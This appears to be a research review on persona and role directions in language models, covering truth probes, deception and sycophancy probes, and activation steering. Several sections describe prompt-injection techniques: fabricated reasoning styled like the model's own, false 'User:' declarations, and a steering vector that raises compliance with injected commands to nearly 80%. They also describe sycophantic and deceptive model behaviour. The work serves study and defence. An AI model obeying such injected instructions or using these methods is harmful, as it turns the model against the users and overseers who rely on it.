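Emergent misalignment, which researchers explain as a change of persona, limits the claim about role directions. Nadaf prevented it by projecting out a persona subspace during training, and Beckmann and Butlin propose that the training that causes it moves the model along a persona direction. If they are right, moving a model along some persona directions also changes what its activations represent as true. Persona would then be separate from what the model represents as true when it plays Darwin, but not when it has become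 malicious.

A less damaging explanation is that fine-tuning, which changes many weights at once, could alter persona and truth separately. Adding Nadaf's persona subspace to the original model produces harmful answers without any training, so one could test this explanation by measuring the truth scores during that intervention. If the scores for atrocity denial rose, the persona directions themselves would be responsible.

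### True or merely plausible

A truth probe may track how often people assert a claim, or how well the claim fits with other text, since true statements in the training data usually have both properties. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and their results give some reason to take it seriously. In Llama, the false beliefs had an average score of 0.43 after ordinary fine-tuning, which had raised it by 0.05. They therefore scored about 0.38 in the original model, more than a third of the way from false to true, without any persona. This may be because some false claims, such as that an aether carries light, appear in many books, unlike the claim that Paris is in Germany.

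The researchers used a second probe to check that the first wasn't simply detecting what the character would say. The second probe was 95.2% accurate at distinguishing claims the character would have believed from those it would have rejected, and its direction was nearly orthogonal to the truth direction (cosine −0.003). This rules out the possibility that the first probe was only detecting the character's views, but it could still be detecting plausibility rather than truth. Separating those two would require true statements that people rarely make and false ones that they often repeat.

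Stable truth scores also cover only the statements that researchers give the model. Truth probes don't measure the quantities and plans that the model works out as it goes, which make up most of the task information in a calculation. For example, "5 × 16 is 80" could score as true under every persona, even if a model in the role of a frustrated assistant no longer represented the 16 halfway through a long problem.

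### Conversations that reverse the readings

Role-play can change truth readings even without training. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, gave Gemma 3 27B yes/no questions followed by each of the two answers, and read the activation at the word "Yes" or "No". If φ(q, a) is the probe's score for answer a to question q, their measure is

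margin = Σ [φ(q, correct answer) − φ(q, wrong answer)]

summed over all the questions. It is positive when the correct answers look more factual and negative when the wrong ones do.

A simple prompt can reverse such a probe's readings. After the user declared an "opposite day" and the model gave a few reversed answers, the margin became negative even for basic science questions. The probe could have been tracking which answer the situation called for, so Lampinen and colleagues trained a more robust probe that also had to give correct readings on opposite day.

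The new probe still failed in longer role-play. The tests replayed one conversation in which the model discusses its own consciousness and another in which it explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The margins for general science questions stayed roughly the same, but those for questions about the conversation's topic became negative. The model's answers changed similarly. Its accuracy on general questions fell from 99% to 95% in both conversations, while its accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 77.8% to zero.

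The changes followed the role closely. When the model played both sides of an argument about whether it was conscious, the readings switched back and forth as the speaker changed. Science fiction stories on similar themes had much less effect. After the chakra conversation, adding one exchange in which the model criticised its earlier replies partly reversed the change in the readings. Lampinen and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was playing a role and had not changed its beliefs.

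The reading probably does show what the current character holds to be true. If so, it doesn't support the claim that role and task information are separate, because that claim requires a record of the facts that stays the same when the role changes. Another direction might still hold such a record. Finding it would require a probe that reads the original facts correctly during the chakra conversation.

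The disagreement with the Darwin experiment may come from what the model had already said. In the chakra conversation, the model's earlier replies argue for the claims being tested, whereas the prompts for historical personas describe a character without going through its false beliefs one by one. One study also took its readings at a one-word answer, and the other at the end of a full statement in a user message. The position of the reading alone probably doesn't explain the disagreement, because Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results when they moved the statements into the model's own turn. Testing the claims about the aether before and after a long conversation in which the model defends them as Darwin would help settle this.

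### Deception probes in persona coordinates

Persona directions might also contain information about honesty. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, used them to address a common failure of deception probes, which often work on the data set they were trained on and fail on others. They had Llama 3.2 3B answer questions as eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as an archivist. From the average activation for each character, they computed the three main directions of variation, u₁, u₂ and u₃. They then replaced each activation h with just three numbers,

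(h·u₁, h·u₂, h·u₃)

and trained a probe on those. They built a similar set of directions for sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement).

The tests used five deception data sets and five sycophancy data sets. The deception sets include role-played lies, deception under instruction and harmful choices under pressure. For most pairs of data sets, a probe trained on one worked better on the other when it used persona coordinates. The gains were largest where the ordinary probe had transferred poorly, and transfer got worse for some pairs where it had already worked well. The sycophancy sets formed two groups, and most of the improvement was in transfer between the groups. Directions built from both kinds of character also helped probes transfer between deception and sycophancy.

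These results show that persona coordinates contain information about whether a speaker is being deceptive, but not that they record which statements are true. The characters answered questions about disclosure, such as how much damaging context to include in a technically accurate summary. A spin doctor can mislead people without saying anything false, and an honest archivist can say something false by mistake. The coordinates may describe the speaker's willingness to withhold information, which is a property of the persona and so fits the claim that persona directions are separate from task information.

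In many deception data sets, however, the deceptive replies are also false, so a probe could succeed by detecting either deception or falsehood. Testing it on misleading replies that contain only true statements, and on honest errors such as "5 × 16 is 96", would separate the two. If the persona coordinates varied with honest errors as well as with deception, they would overlap with task information.

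### Persona prompts and accuracy

A persona often lowers a model's accuracy, even if it leaves the model's knowledge intact. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) found that accuracy on MMLU fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with a minimal expert persona and 66.3% with a long one. In one example, Mistral-7B without a persona correctly gave 35/36 as the probability of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice. With a maths expert persona, it counted nine outcomes below 3, when there is only one.

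The same personas improved other results. A detailed "Safety Monitor" persona raised the refusal rate on one set of jailbreak prompts from 53.2% to 70.9%. Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona puts the model into an instruction-following mode that interferes with recall, but they did not test this. They also distinguish knowledge tasks, which personas harm, from style tasks, which personas help, but the results do not fully fit this division. On a test in which another model graded the replies, expert personas lowered the scores for maths and coding but raised those for reasoning and science.

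A wider study found less harm from expert personas and more from irrelevant details. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and maths. Expert personas helped or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of the tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert. But giving a model a name or favourite colour significantly changed performance on 14% to 59% of tasks, usually for the worse, with drops of almost 30 percentage points in extreme cases. These figures use the worst result among 12 names or six colours, so they overstate the effect of a typical name or colour. On average, irrelevant details still lowered accuracy significantly.

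When a persona lowers accuracy, it may have prevented the model from retrieving the answer, or the model may have retrieved the answer and not used it. Only the first case counts against the claim that the model's knowledge is preserved under the persona. Even then, the loss is temporary, because the prompt does not change the model's weights.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues gave models personas with different levels of education, and each step up in education raised accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on average. A model playing an uneducated person may know the answer but give a wrong one because the role calls for it. A persona's fondness for green gives the model no reason to answer wrongly, so if that persona lowers accuracy, failure to retrieve the answer seems a more likely explanation.

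Attempts to restore the lost accuracy don't settle which explanation is right. Luz de Araujo and colleagues told models to ignore irrelevant attributes, or had them answer without a persona first and then revise in character. These strategies reduced the effect of names and colours in the two largest models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, but did not help the smaller ones. Telling a model to ignore a persona's favourite colour adds no subject knowledge, so the larger models must still have had access to the facts. The instruction could have worked by helping the models retrieve the facts or use facts they had already retrieved. Some of the errors may not involve knowledge, because the researchers extracted answers by matching patterns in the text, and a persona that changed the format of a reply could have caused a correct answer to be marked wrong.

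As with role vectors, a probe for the correct answer could distinguish the explanations. If the probe still finds the correct option on questions that the model gets wrong only in character, the model retrieved the answer but didn't use it. If neither that probe nor a new one trained on the persona runs can find it, the persona probably prevented retrieval.

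## Directions that can be read but do not control behaviour

Work on role directions also shows a gap between what a probe can read and what a model uses. In several experiments from 2026, researchers could use a direction to identify a role or a related property with high accuracy, but steering along it had little effect. In others, steering worked but also changed behaviour that the researchers wanted to keep.

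### The dispute over role probes

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone hides an instruction in a web page or other document, hoping that a model will obey it. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye and colleagues introduced a version that adds fabricated reasoning resembling the model's own. It succeeded 60% of the time against leading models that otherwise almost never complied. They explain that the style makes the model misjudge who is speaking and therefore comply. Their main evidence is that, before the model has written anything, a probe's role reading predicts whether the attack will succeed. They validate the probes through such predictions, not by steering the model.

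In the LessWrong replication mentioned earlier, Owain Mogford tested whether the role reading reflects a cause of compliance or merely accompanies it. Mogford steered gpt-oss-20b along the probe's direction for "reasoning" while the model processed 16 harmful requests. Each request came with fabricated reasoning, either in the model's style or in a plainer rewording. When steering brought the readings for both versions to about 0.93, the plain version still succeeded only 25% of the time, compared with 75% for the styled version.

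Mogford withdrew the conclusion that the reading doesn't matter after a further check. He computed a second direction by comparing successful attacks with refused ones, so steering along it should have changed compliance, but it barely did. Pushing the plain prompts towards compliance changed the number of successes from four to three out of 16, and pushing the styled prompts towards refusal changed it from 12 to 10. If a direction built to change compliance has no clear effect in this set-up, the failure of the role direction means little.

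Mogford also tried a stronger intervention, patching, which copied the activations for the plain version of the reasoning into runs with the styled version. This cut the attack's success rate from 75% to 25%, but so did a random change of the same size. Enlarging only the part of the change that lay in the role subspace worked no better than enlarging a random four-dimensional part. Any large enough disturbance seems to stop the attack, so the experiment does not show that role caused the drop.

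In a comment on Mogford's post, a member of Ye's team accepted that the probes measure role downstream of its cause, and said that the team's early steering successes had not proved robust. But the commenter argued that one can show that role confusion causes injections without knowing which direction to steer. One of the original experiments kept the command the same and changed only the declaration before it, for example from "Tool:" to "User:". The more strongly the probes measured the command as user text, the more often the attack succeeded. Compliance can't have caused the probe reading, because the reading came first. A hidden common cause would have to vary with the real role markers, respond to false declarations and influence compliance, and the commenter argued that anything that does all this is role identity or part of it.

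This is a reasonable argument that something like role matters, but its last step is not fully justified. "User:" might also suggest that a new request is starting, which could make the model more likely to treat the next words as an instruction without changing its record of who wrote them. Counting this effect as part of role makes the claim true but much less specific. By the reply's own account, the argument is also weaker for fabricated reasoning, because rewording a passage changes many things at once. Even if the argument is right, it shows only that role affects behaviour, not that it does so through a direction.

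A follow-up experiment on the same model found a direction that does control behaviour. This direction is the difference between the command's mean activations after a user declaration and after a tool declaration. Adding it at layer 11 raised the success rate of a command declared as tool output from almost zero to nearly 80%, and subtracting it from a command declared as user text lowered the success rate to almost zero. The follow-up suggests that the probe directions failed because training optimised them for prediction, and that style may be too varied to lie along one axis.

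The two results are compatible. The follow-up used a difference in means instead of a probe's weights, but it also studied a different attack, so it does not show which change made steering succeed. Its vector may also represent whether the model should obey a command, not only who wrote it, since the model should obey commands that appear to come from the user. The follow-up did not measure whether the steered model could still summarise the web page correctly, so it supports modulation but not preservation.

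*CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) found that the role axis was causally tied to obeying injected instructions in one model but not in another. Its defence against injection therefore uses a direction derived by comparing cases where a model followed an injected instruction with cases where it resisted. The direction is kept only if subtracting it reduces obedience and adding it increases obedience. Two directions that separated attacks cleanly did not change the model's behaviour when used for steering. The final vector combines the behavioural direction with the role axis in a ratio of eight to one on gpt-oss-20b, and leaves out the role axis on Qwen3-30B.

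### Which of two instructions wins

If the system prompt specifies plain English and the user asks for JSON, the model can't follow both instructions. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested such conflicts with 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, using software to check which one each reply followed. Llama-3.1-8B followed the system prompt in only 10% of conflicts, although it followed almost every instruction that appeared without a conflicting one.

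The outcome was nevertheless easy to read from Llama's activations before it began to reply. The best probe was 97% accurate on a balanced sample. Some conflicts nearly always end the same way, so the probe should be compared with a stronger baseline than the 50% expected from guessing. A classifier given only the conflict, the phrasing of the instructions and which side had which instruction reached 80%, 17 percentage points below the probe.

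Several quite different directions could be used to read the outcome. Balp-Straffon and colleagues compared the plain difference in means, m, with Σ⁻¹m, which accounts for the coordinates' variances and correlations. The two had an average cosine of 0.022 across layers, hardly more than the 1/64 typical of random directions in this model. Suppose the groups differ by m = (10, 1), and the two coordinates are uncorrelated with variances of 1,000 and 1. The groups are about 0.3 standard deviations apart along the first coordinate and 1 apart along the second, so a good classifier relies mostly on the second. Σ⁻¹m is (0.01, 1), which has a cosine of only 0.11 with m. Adding Σ⁻¹m to an activation hardly changes the first coordinate, where the group means differ most. If later layers respond mainly to that coordinate, Σ⁻¹m will steer the model less effectively than m, even though it classifies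 the groups better.

Attempts to make Llama follow the system prompt had a similar result. The tests used four pairs of conflicting instructions (JSON or plain text, bullets or numbers, past or present tense, and "Hello" or "Greetings" as the first word), and each pair was also tested with the instructions swapped. All the directions in the table come from layer 12, and the percentages exclude broken or repetitive replies.

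| Direction added | Strength | Replies that followed the system |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 13.2% |
| Probe for a single conflict (four tested) | 5 | 11% to 26% |
| Average of the four probes | 5 | 39.5% |
| Average of the four probes | 7 | 53.0% |
| Σ⁻¹m for all four conflicts together | not given | 15.6% |

The last direction separated the outcomes best but did little to control behaviour, and it introduced refusals and repetition. The average of the four probes worked far better than any one of them, probably because each probe combines a component shared by all the conflicts with one specific to its own conflict, such as a preference for JSON. If the specific component is twice as long as the shared one and orthogonal to it, a single probe has a cosine of 0.45 with the shared component. If the specific components are also orthogonal to each other, averaging four such probes halves the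 length of the specific part and raises the cosine to 0.71.

This explanation is incomplete. A single logistic probe trained on all four conflicts together had high cosine similarity to the average but steered less well. Balp-Straffon and colleagues attribute the weaker steering to the conflicts with the largest differences dominating the probe. They also don't report steering with the plain difference in means, which is the obvious comparison and the kind of vector that succeeded in the role-declaration experiment.

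It is also doubtful that the average represents the system's authority in general. For lists and opening words, steering worked whichever instruction the system gave. For JSON, it worked when the system asked for plain English but not when the system asked for JSON, and for tense it also worked in only one arrangement. A vector that favoured plain English would produce the JSON result without containing any information about role. Some of the apparent success with tense came from the checking software, which counted any reply without past-tense verbs as present tense. One steered reply passed by switching to the future tense.

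Probes in two other models give further reason to doubt a common direction. A probe trained on one category of conflict was on average 50% accurate on other categories in Qwen2.5-7B and 56% in gpt-oss-20b. The model's choice can be read within each category, but a probe trained on formatting conflicts, for example, is little help in predicting the choice between two languages.

### Instructions and data

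Even within one user message, a sentence can be either an instruction to carry out or data to process. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) call this the sentence's source role in *Readable Before Actionable*. They placed commands such as "Calculate 24 plus 76" after either "Execute this request" or "Summarize this note", with and without quotation marks around the command, and trained a probe to distinguish the two roles. In the strictest test, they reversed the association between role and quotation marks after training. The probe still ranked a random instruction above a random piece of data 92.4% of the time in Qwen2.5-7B and 91.8% in Llama-3.1-8B. A classifier that used only length, position, punctuation and similar features performed at chance.

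The test rules out quotation marks as the explanation, but the two conditions also differ in task. The model has to work out 100 to execute the request, but not to summarise the note. The probe may therefore detect what the model is about to do as much as the status of the text.

The role probe also depended little on where the text came from. Yu and colleagues found the directions that identified three channels (tool outputs, Slack messages and stored memories) and projected them out. The probe's ranking accuracy fell only from 0.972 to 0.958. They also report an angle of 81.2° between the role direction and the channel subspace, which is a squared cosine of 0.0234. Under the k/d rule, a random direction in Qwen's 3,584 dimensions would overlap this much only with a subspace of about 84 dimensions. The means of three channels differ along at most two dimensions, for which the overlap expected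 by chance is 0.0006. If the channel subspace is that small, its overlap with the role direction is still small but about 40 times what chance would give. The probe's accuracy after the channel directions were removed is therefore better evidence of separation than the angle.

Their patching experiment appears to show that the role direction also controls behaviour. They took pairs of requests, one for the weather and one for a sum, and recorded which tool Qwen chose. They then replaced part of the last token's activation with the corresponding part from the other request. The table shows how often the choice of tool switched:

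| Layer | Whole activation | Role coordinate only | Everything except the role coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 16 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 18 | 100% | 82% | 4% |
| 20 | 100% | 96% | 6% |
| 22 | 100% | 98% | 7% |

Yu and colleagues emphasise the difference between early and late layers. A probe can read the role in earlier layers than those where a patch along the role direction affects the choice of tool. But replacing the entire activation in the early layers had no effect on the choice either. The information about tools had probably not yet reached the last token, so attention could bring it in later from the unedited words of the request. The early failures therefore reflect where the decision reaches that token rather than a particular weakness of the role direction.

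The successes at late layers are a bigger problem for the claim that role and task are separate. Both requests are genuine user instructions, so they have the same role, and swapping their role coordinates should have little effect. Instead, the swap nearly always made the model call a weather service rather than a calculator. At these layers, the direction computed from instructions and data must contain information about which tool the model will call. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their pairs differ in tool, and that the test measures sensitivity along the direction, not the effect of role alone. A useful follow-up would repeat the patch on pairs that need the same tool and differ only in whether the command is an instruction.

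The role direction from these simple prompts did not stop realistic attacks. When Yu and colleagues tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents read messages that contain injected commands, attack success rates stayed near their starting level. They had to compute new directions by comparing attacks that succeeded with attacks that failed. These directions worked on new attacks in the same channel but had much less effect in other channels. For instance, a direction from tool outputs greatly reduced attacks through tool outputs but left those through Slack and memory almost unchanged. After they removed the channel subspace, the intervention kept 96% of its effect within a channel, so the part of the direction that identifies the channel probably isn't what limits transfer.

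A direction that can control behaviour may also fail when the edit is made at the wrong position. In Qwen, editing the last token before an action reduced successful attacks from 84% to 31%, whereas the same edit at a random token had almost no effect. At a later layer, editing a single token was much less effective in tasks that had already run for three or more steps. Editing the whole tool output largely restored the effect, perhaps because the unedited tokens had been supplying the injected command again. A study that tests only one position and finds no effect may therefore have missed a direction that works at another.

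### Less flattery, and less agreement with the truth

A direction can control behaviour without having the intended effect. Sycophancy is part of a model's manner, so reducing it should not stop the model from agreeing with true statements. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) tested this by presenting Llama-3-8B-Instruct with both sides of 25 topics in separate conversations. In one conversation, the user might say that cats are better than dogs or that the Earth is flat, and in another, that dogs are better than cats or that the Earth is round.

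A model that agrees with both claims about pets is probably being sycophantic, while one that always prefers cats may just have an opinion. Testing both sides distinguishes these cases and shows whether the intervention harms correct agreement. Testing only flat-Earth claims would not show this harm, because the model already rejects them.

Buchan computed the difference in mean activations between replies that disagreed and replies that agreed, and added it at layer 8. Agreement fell by 89% on sycophantic topics, from a starting level of 93%, and by 14% on factual statements, from 96%. The vector also made the model less likely to affirm that the Earth is round. On a subset of the items, the gap between the two kinds of agreement was 75 percentage points with this vector and 7 with a random one, so the selectivity was not a general result of disturbing the model.

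This side effect can occur even when sycophantic and factual agreement are represented separately. Buchan computed one subspace from activations where the model agreed out of sycophancy and another from activations where it agreed with facts. Their overlap was 0.15, compared with 0.32 for random divisions of the same activations. The steering vector still overlapped almost equally with both. A vector can do this however separate the subspaces are. For example, if sycophantic agreement lies along (1, 0) and factual agreement along (0, 1), a vector computed from all agreement could be (1, 1), and subtracting it would reduce both.

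Neither the overlap nor the size of the activations explains why sycophantic agreement fell so much further. Buchan suggests that the change may grow differently as the model writes its reply, or that individual attention heads may keep the two kinds of agreement separate before their outputs mix in the residual stream. The second idea fits the finding by Izawa and colleagues that steering a few heads did less damage than steering the whole stream.

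How much steering reduced agreement with true statements depended on the role the prompt gave the model. Most of the experiment used a prompt that asked the model to act as a friend in a casual conversation. With that prompt, steering at half the main strength reduced agreement by only 3%. With a neutral prompt, the same vector lowered agreement from 100% to 70%. There was also almost no sycophancy to remove under the neutral prompt, since the model endorsed the sycophantic topics only 5% of the time. A developer who tested the vector only with the friendly prompt would have greatly underestimated how much it reduced agreement with true statements under the neutral one.

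Steering may not have removed the model's knowledge that the Earth is round. The vector could have made "no" more likely while the model still represented the statement as true, and a truth probe like the one in the Darwin experiment could test this. The result has so far been found in only one model. In Mistral-7B, steering lowered sycophantic agreement only from 96% to 85%, too little for a useful test of its side effects.

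### Vectors far larger than natural changes

Even if steering produces only the intended behaviour, it might work through a mechanism that the model never uses on its own. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested this with function vectors, which are averages of the outputs of certain attention heads when a prompt demonstrates a task. These are task directions, not role directions, but researchers build and add persona vectors in much the same way.

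The prompts for Qwen2.5-7B contained examples of turning present-tense verbs into the past tense, and those for Llama-3.1-8B contained examples of translating English into Spanish, but the answers were shuffled so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task. Adding the function vector should restore the model's ability to do the task. The table shows how far each intervention shifted the model towards the right answer. A score of 1 means the intervention shifted it as far as replacing the last token's activation, at every later layer, with the one from the correctly ordered prompt. All the added vectors have the same length except the reduced vector in the second row.

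| Intervention at one layer | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector for the task | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| The same vector, reduced to the size of the natural change | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Activation from the correctly ordered prompt | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| Natural change for that prompt, enlarged | 0.61 | −0.10 |
| Function vector for a different task | 0.67 | −0.03 |
| Random vector | 0.18 | −0.32 |

The function vectors were 77 times as long as the natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. At the natural size they had almost no effect, and neither did the model's own activation from the correct prompt. The large vectors therefore can't be working by recreating the state that the correct prompt produces at that layer.

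The Qwen results also show why random vectors aren't a sufficient control. The function vector had three times the effect of a random vector, but a vector for an unrelated task worked slightly better, so the effect wasn't specific to the task. Real differences between prompts seem to affect Qwen more than random noise does, whatever those differences are about. In Llama, only the right vector had a substantial effect.

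Shih and colleagues then added each vector at its usual layer and subtracted it at a later one. If the early layers had turned the vector into a lasting record of the task, the effect should have survived the subtraction. In all 14 cases, early subtraction eliminated the task-specific effect. Much of the effect remained only when they subtracted the vector at roughly layers 22 to 24 of Qwen's 28 and 18 to 25 of Llama's 32, so the vector had to stay in the residual stream for most of the network. The same test would be informative for persona vectors, because if a gate had set the model's character early on, that character should survive the subtraction.

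Shih and colleagues also present an edit that the model does use as information. They trained models to track a hidden state through a series of moves and write it down after each one. They then edited the activation at a written state without changing the text. In the two versions of the task, Qwen applied the next move to the edited state 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same rank. When the next move was different, the result changed to match. The edit therefore changed a value that the model used in later computation, rather than just promoting a particular answer.

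An equivalent test for role would apply the same edit to different requests. If the edit makes the model treat a message as the user's, it should change who guesses in a game, whom the model names as the author and whose multiplication error it is willing to correct. Li and colleagues tested the first two with their edits of message role. A vector that only makes a particular reply more likely would pass at most one of these tests.

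### Controls for a steering experiment

The role-probe dispute showed that an experiment that finds no effect needs a positive control. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, ran one for a different property, whether the gains and losses in a prompt were still on paper or already settled. A direction in Gemma 3 4B distinguished the two on new prompts, but steering along it did not consistently change how much the model wagered. For the control, they asked the model which kind of prompt it had read. Steering raised the share it called settled from 14.0% to 19.8%, and steering the opposite way lowered it to 12.0%. The direction therefore had some influence on the model's answers, but so little that the null result for wagers is only moderately informative.

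Steering both ways helps test whether a direction controls behaviour. On a scale from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs, a push towards "settled" raised the average wager by 7 francs, and an equal push towards "on paper" raised it by 12. If the direction controlled risk-taking, opposite pushes would not both raise the wager. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a direction that predicts whether an answer will be correct. The effects depended on the size of the push but not on its sign.

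Some readable directions are no better at controlling behaviour than random vectors of the same length. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) found this across 11,556 replies for a probe direction for how errors spread through a model's written reasoning. Qwen's response to the wrong function vector shows that the comparison should also include meaningful but unrelated directions. A test of a frustration direction, for example, could include vectors for formality or a particular topic, scaled to the same length.

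A direction needs to be tested on new content because it can overfit the examples used to choose it. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tried seven ways of finding a direction that would make a model answer correctly more often. One used reinforcement learning, and its score improved during training, but on 12 new tasks the resulting direction did no better than a random direction of equal size. For a role direction, the test should include new wordings of the role as well as new tasks, and ideally another channel.

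The strength of an added vector should also stay within a natural range, at least for claims about how a model represents role. If the frustration reading averages 2 on plain prompts and 3 on frustrated ones, the experiment should add about 1. A vector that works only at 50 times that amount may control the reply without revealing how frustration normally affects it. A practical defence need not meet this standard. Russinovich's vectors shift activations by 5 to 12 standard deviations of the readings they come from, but are useful because they stop attacks without disabling the agent.

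Finally, the study has to measure task information separately from the role's effect on the reply. Compliance scores alone can mislead. In one setting, Balp-Straffon and colleagues recorded 27.6% compliance with the system even though 98.3% of the replies were endless repetition. Russinovich rejects any defence that succeeds because the model stops acting. For the frustrated assistant, the arithmetic has to be hard enough to expose damage. If the problem changes from 5 × 16 to 5 × 17 while the steering stays on, both the answer and the original probe's reading should change from 80 to 85.
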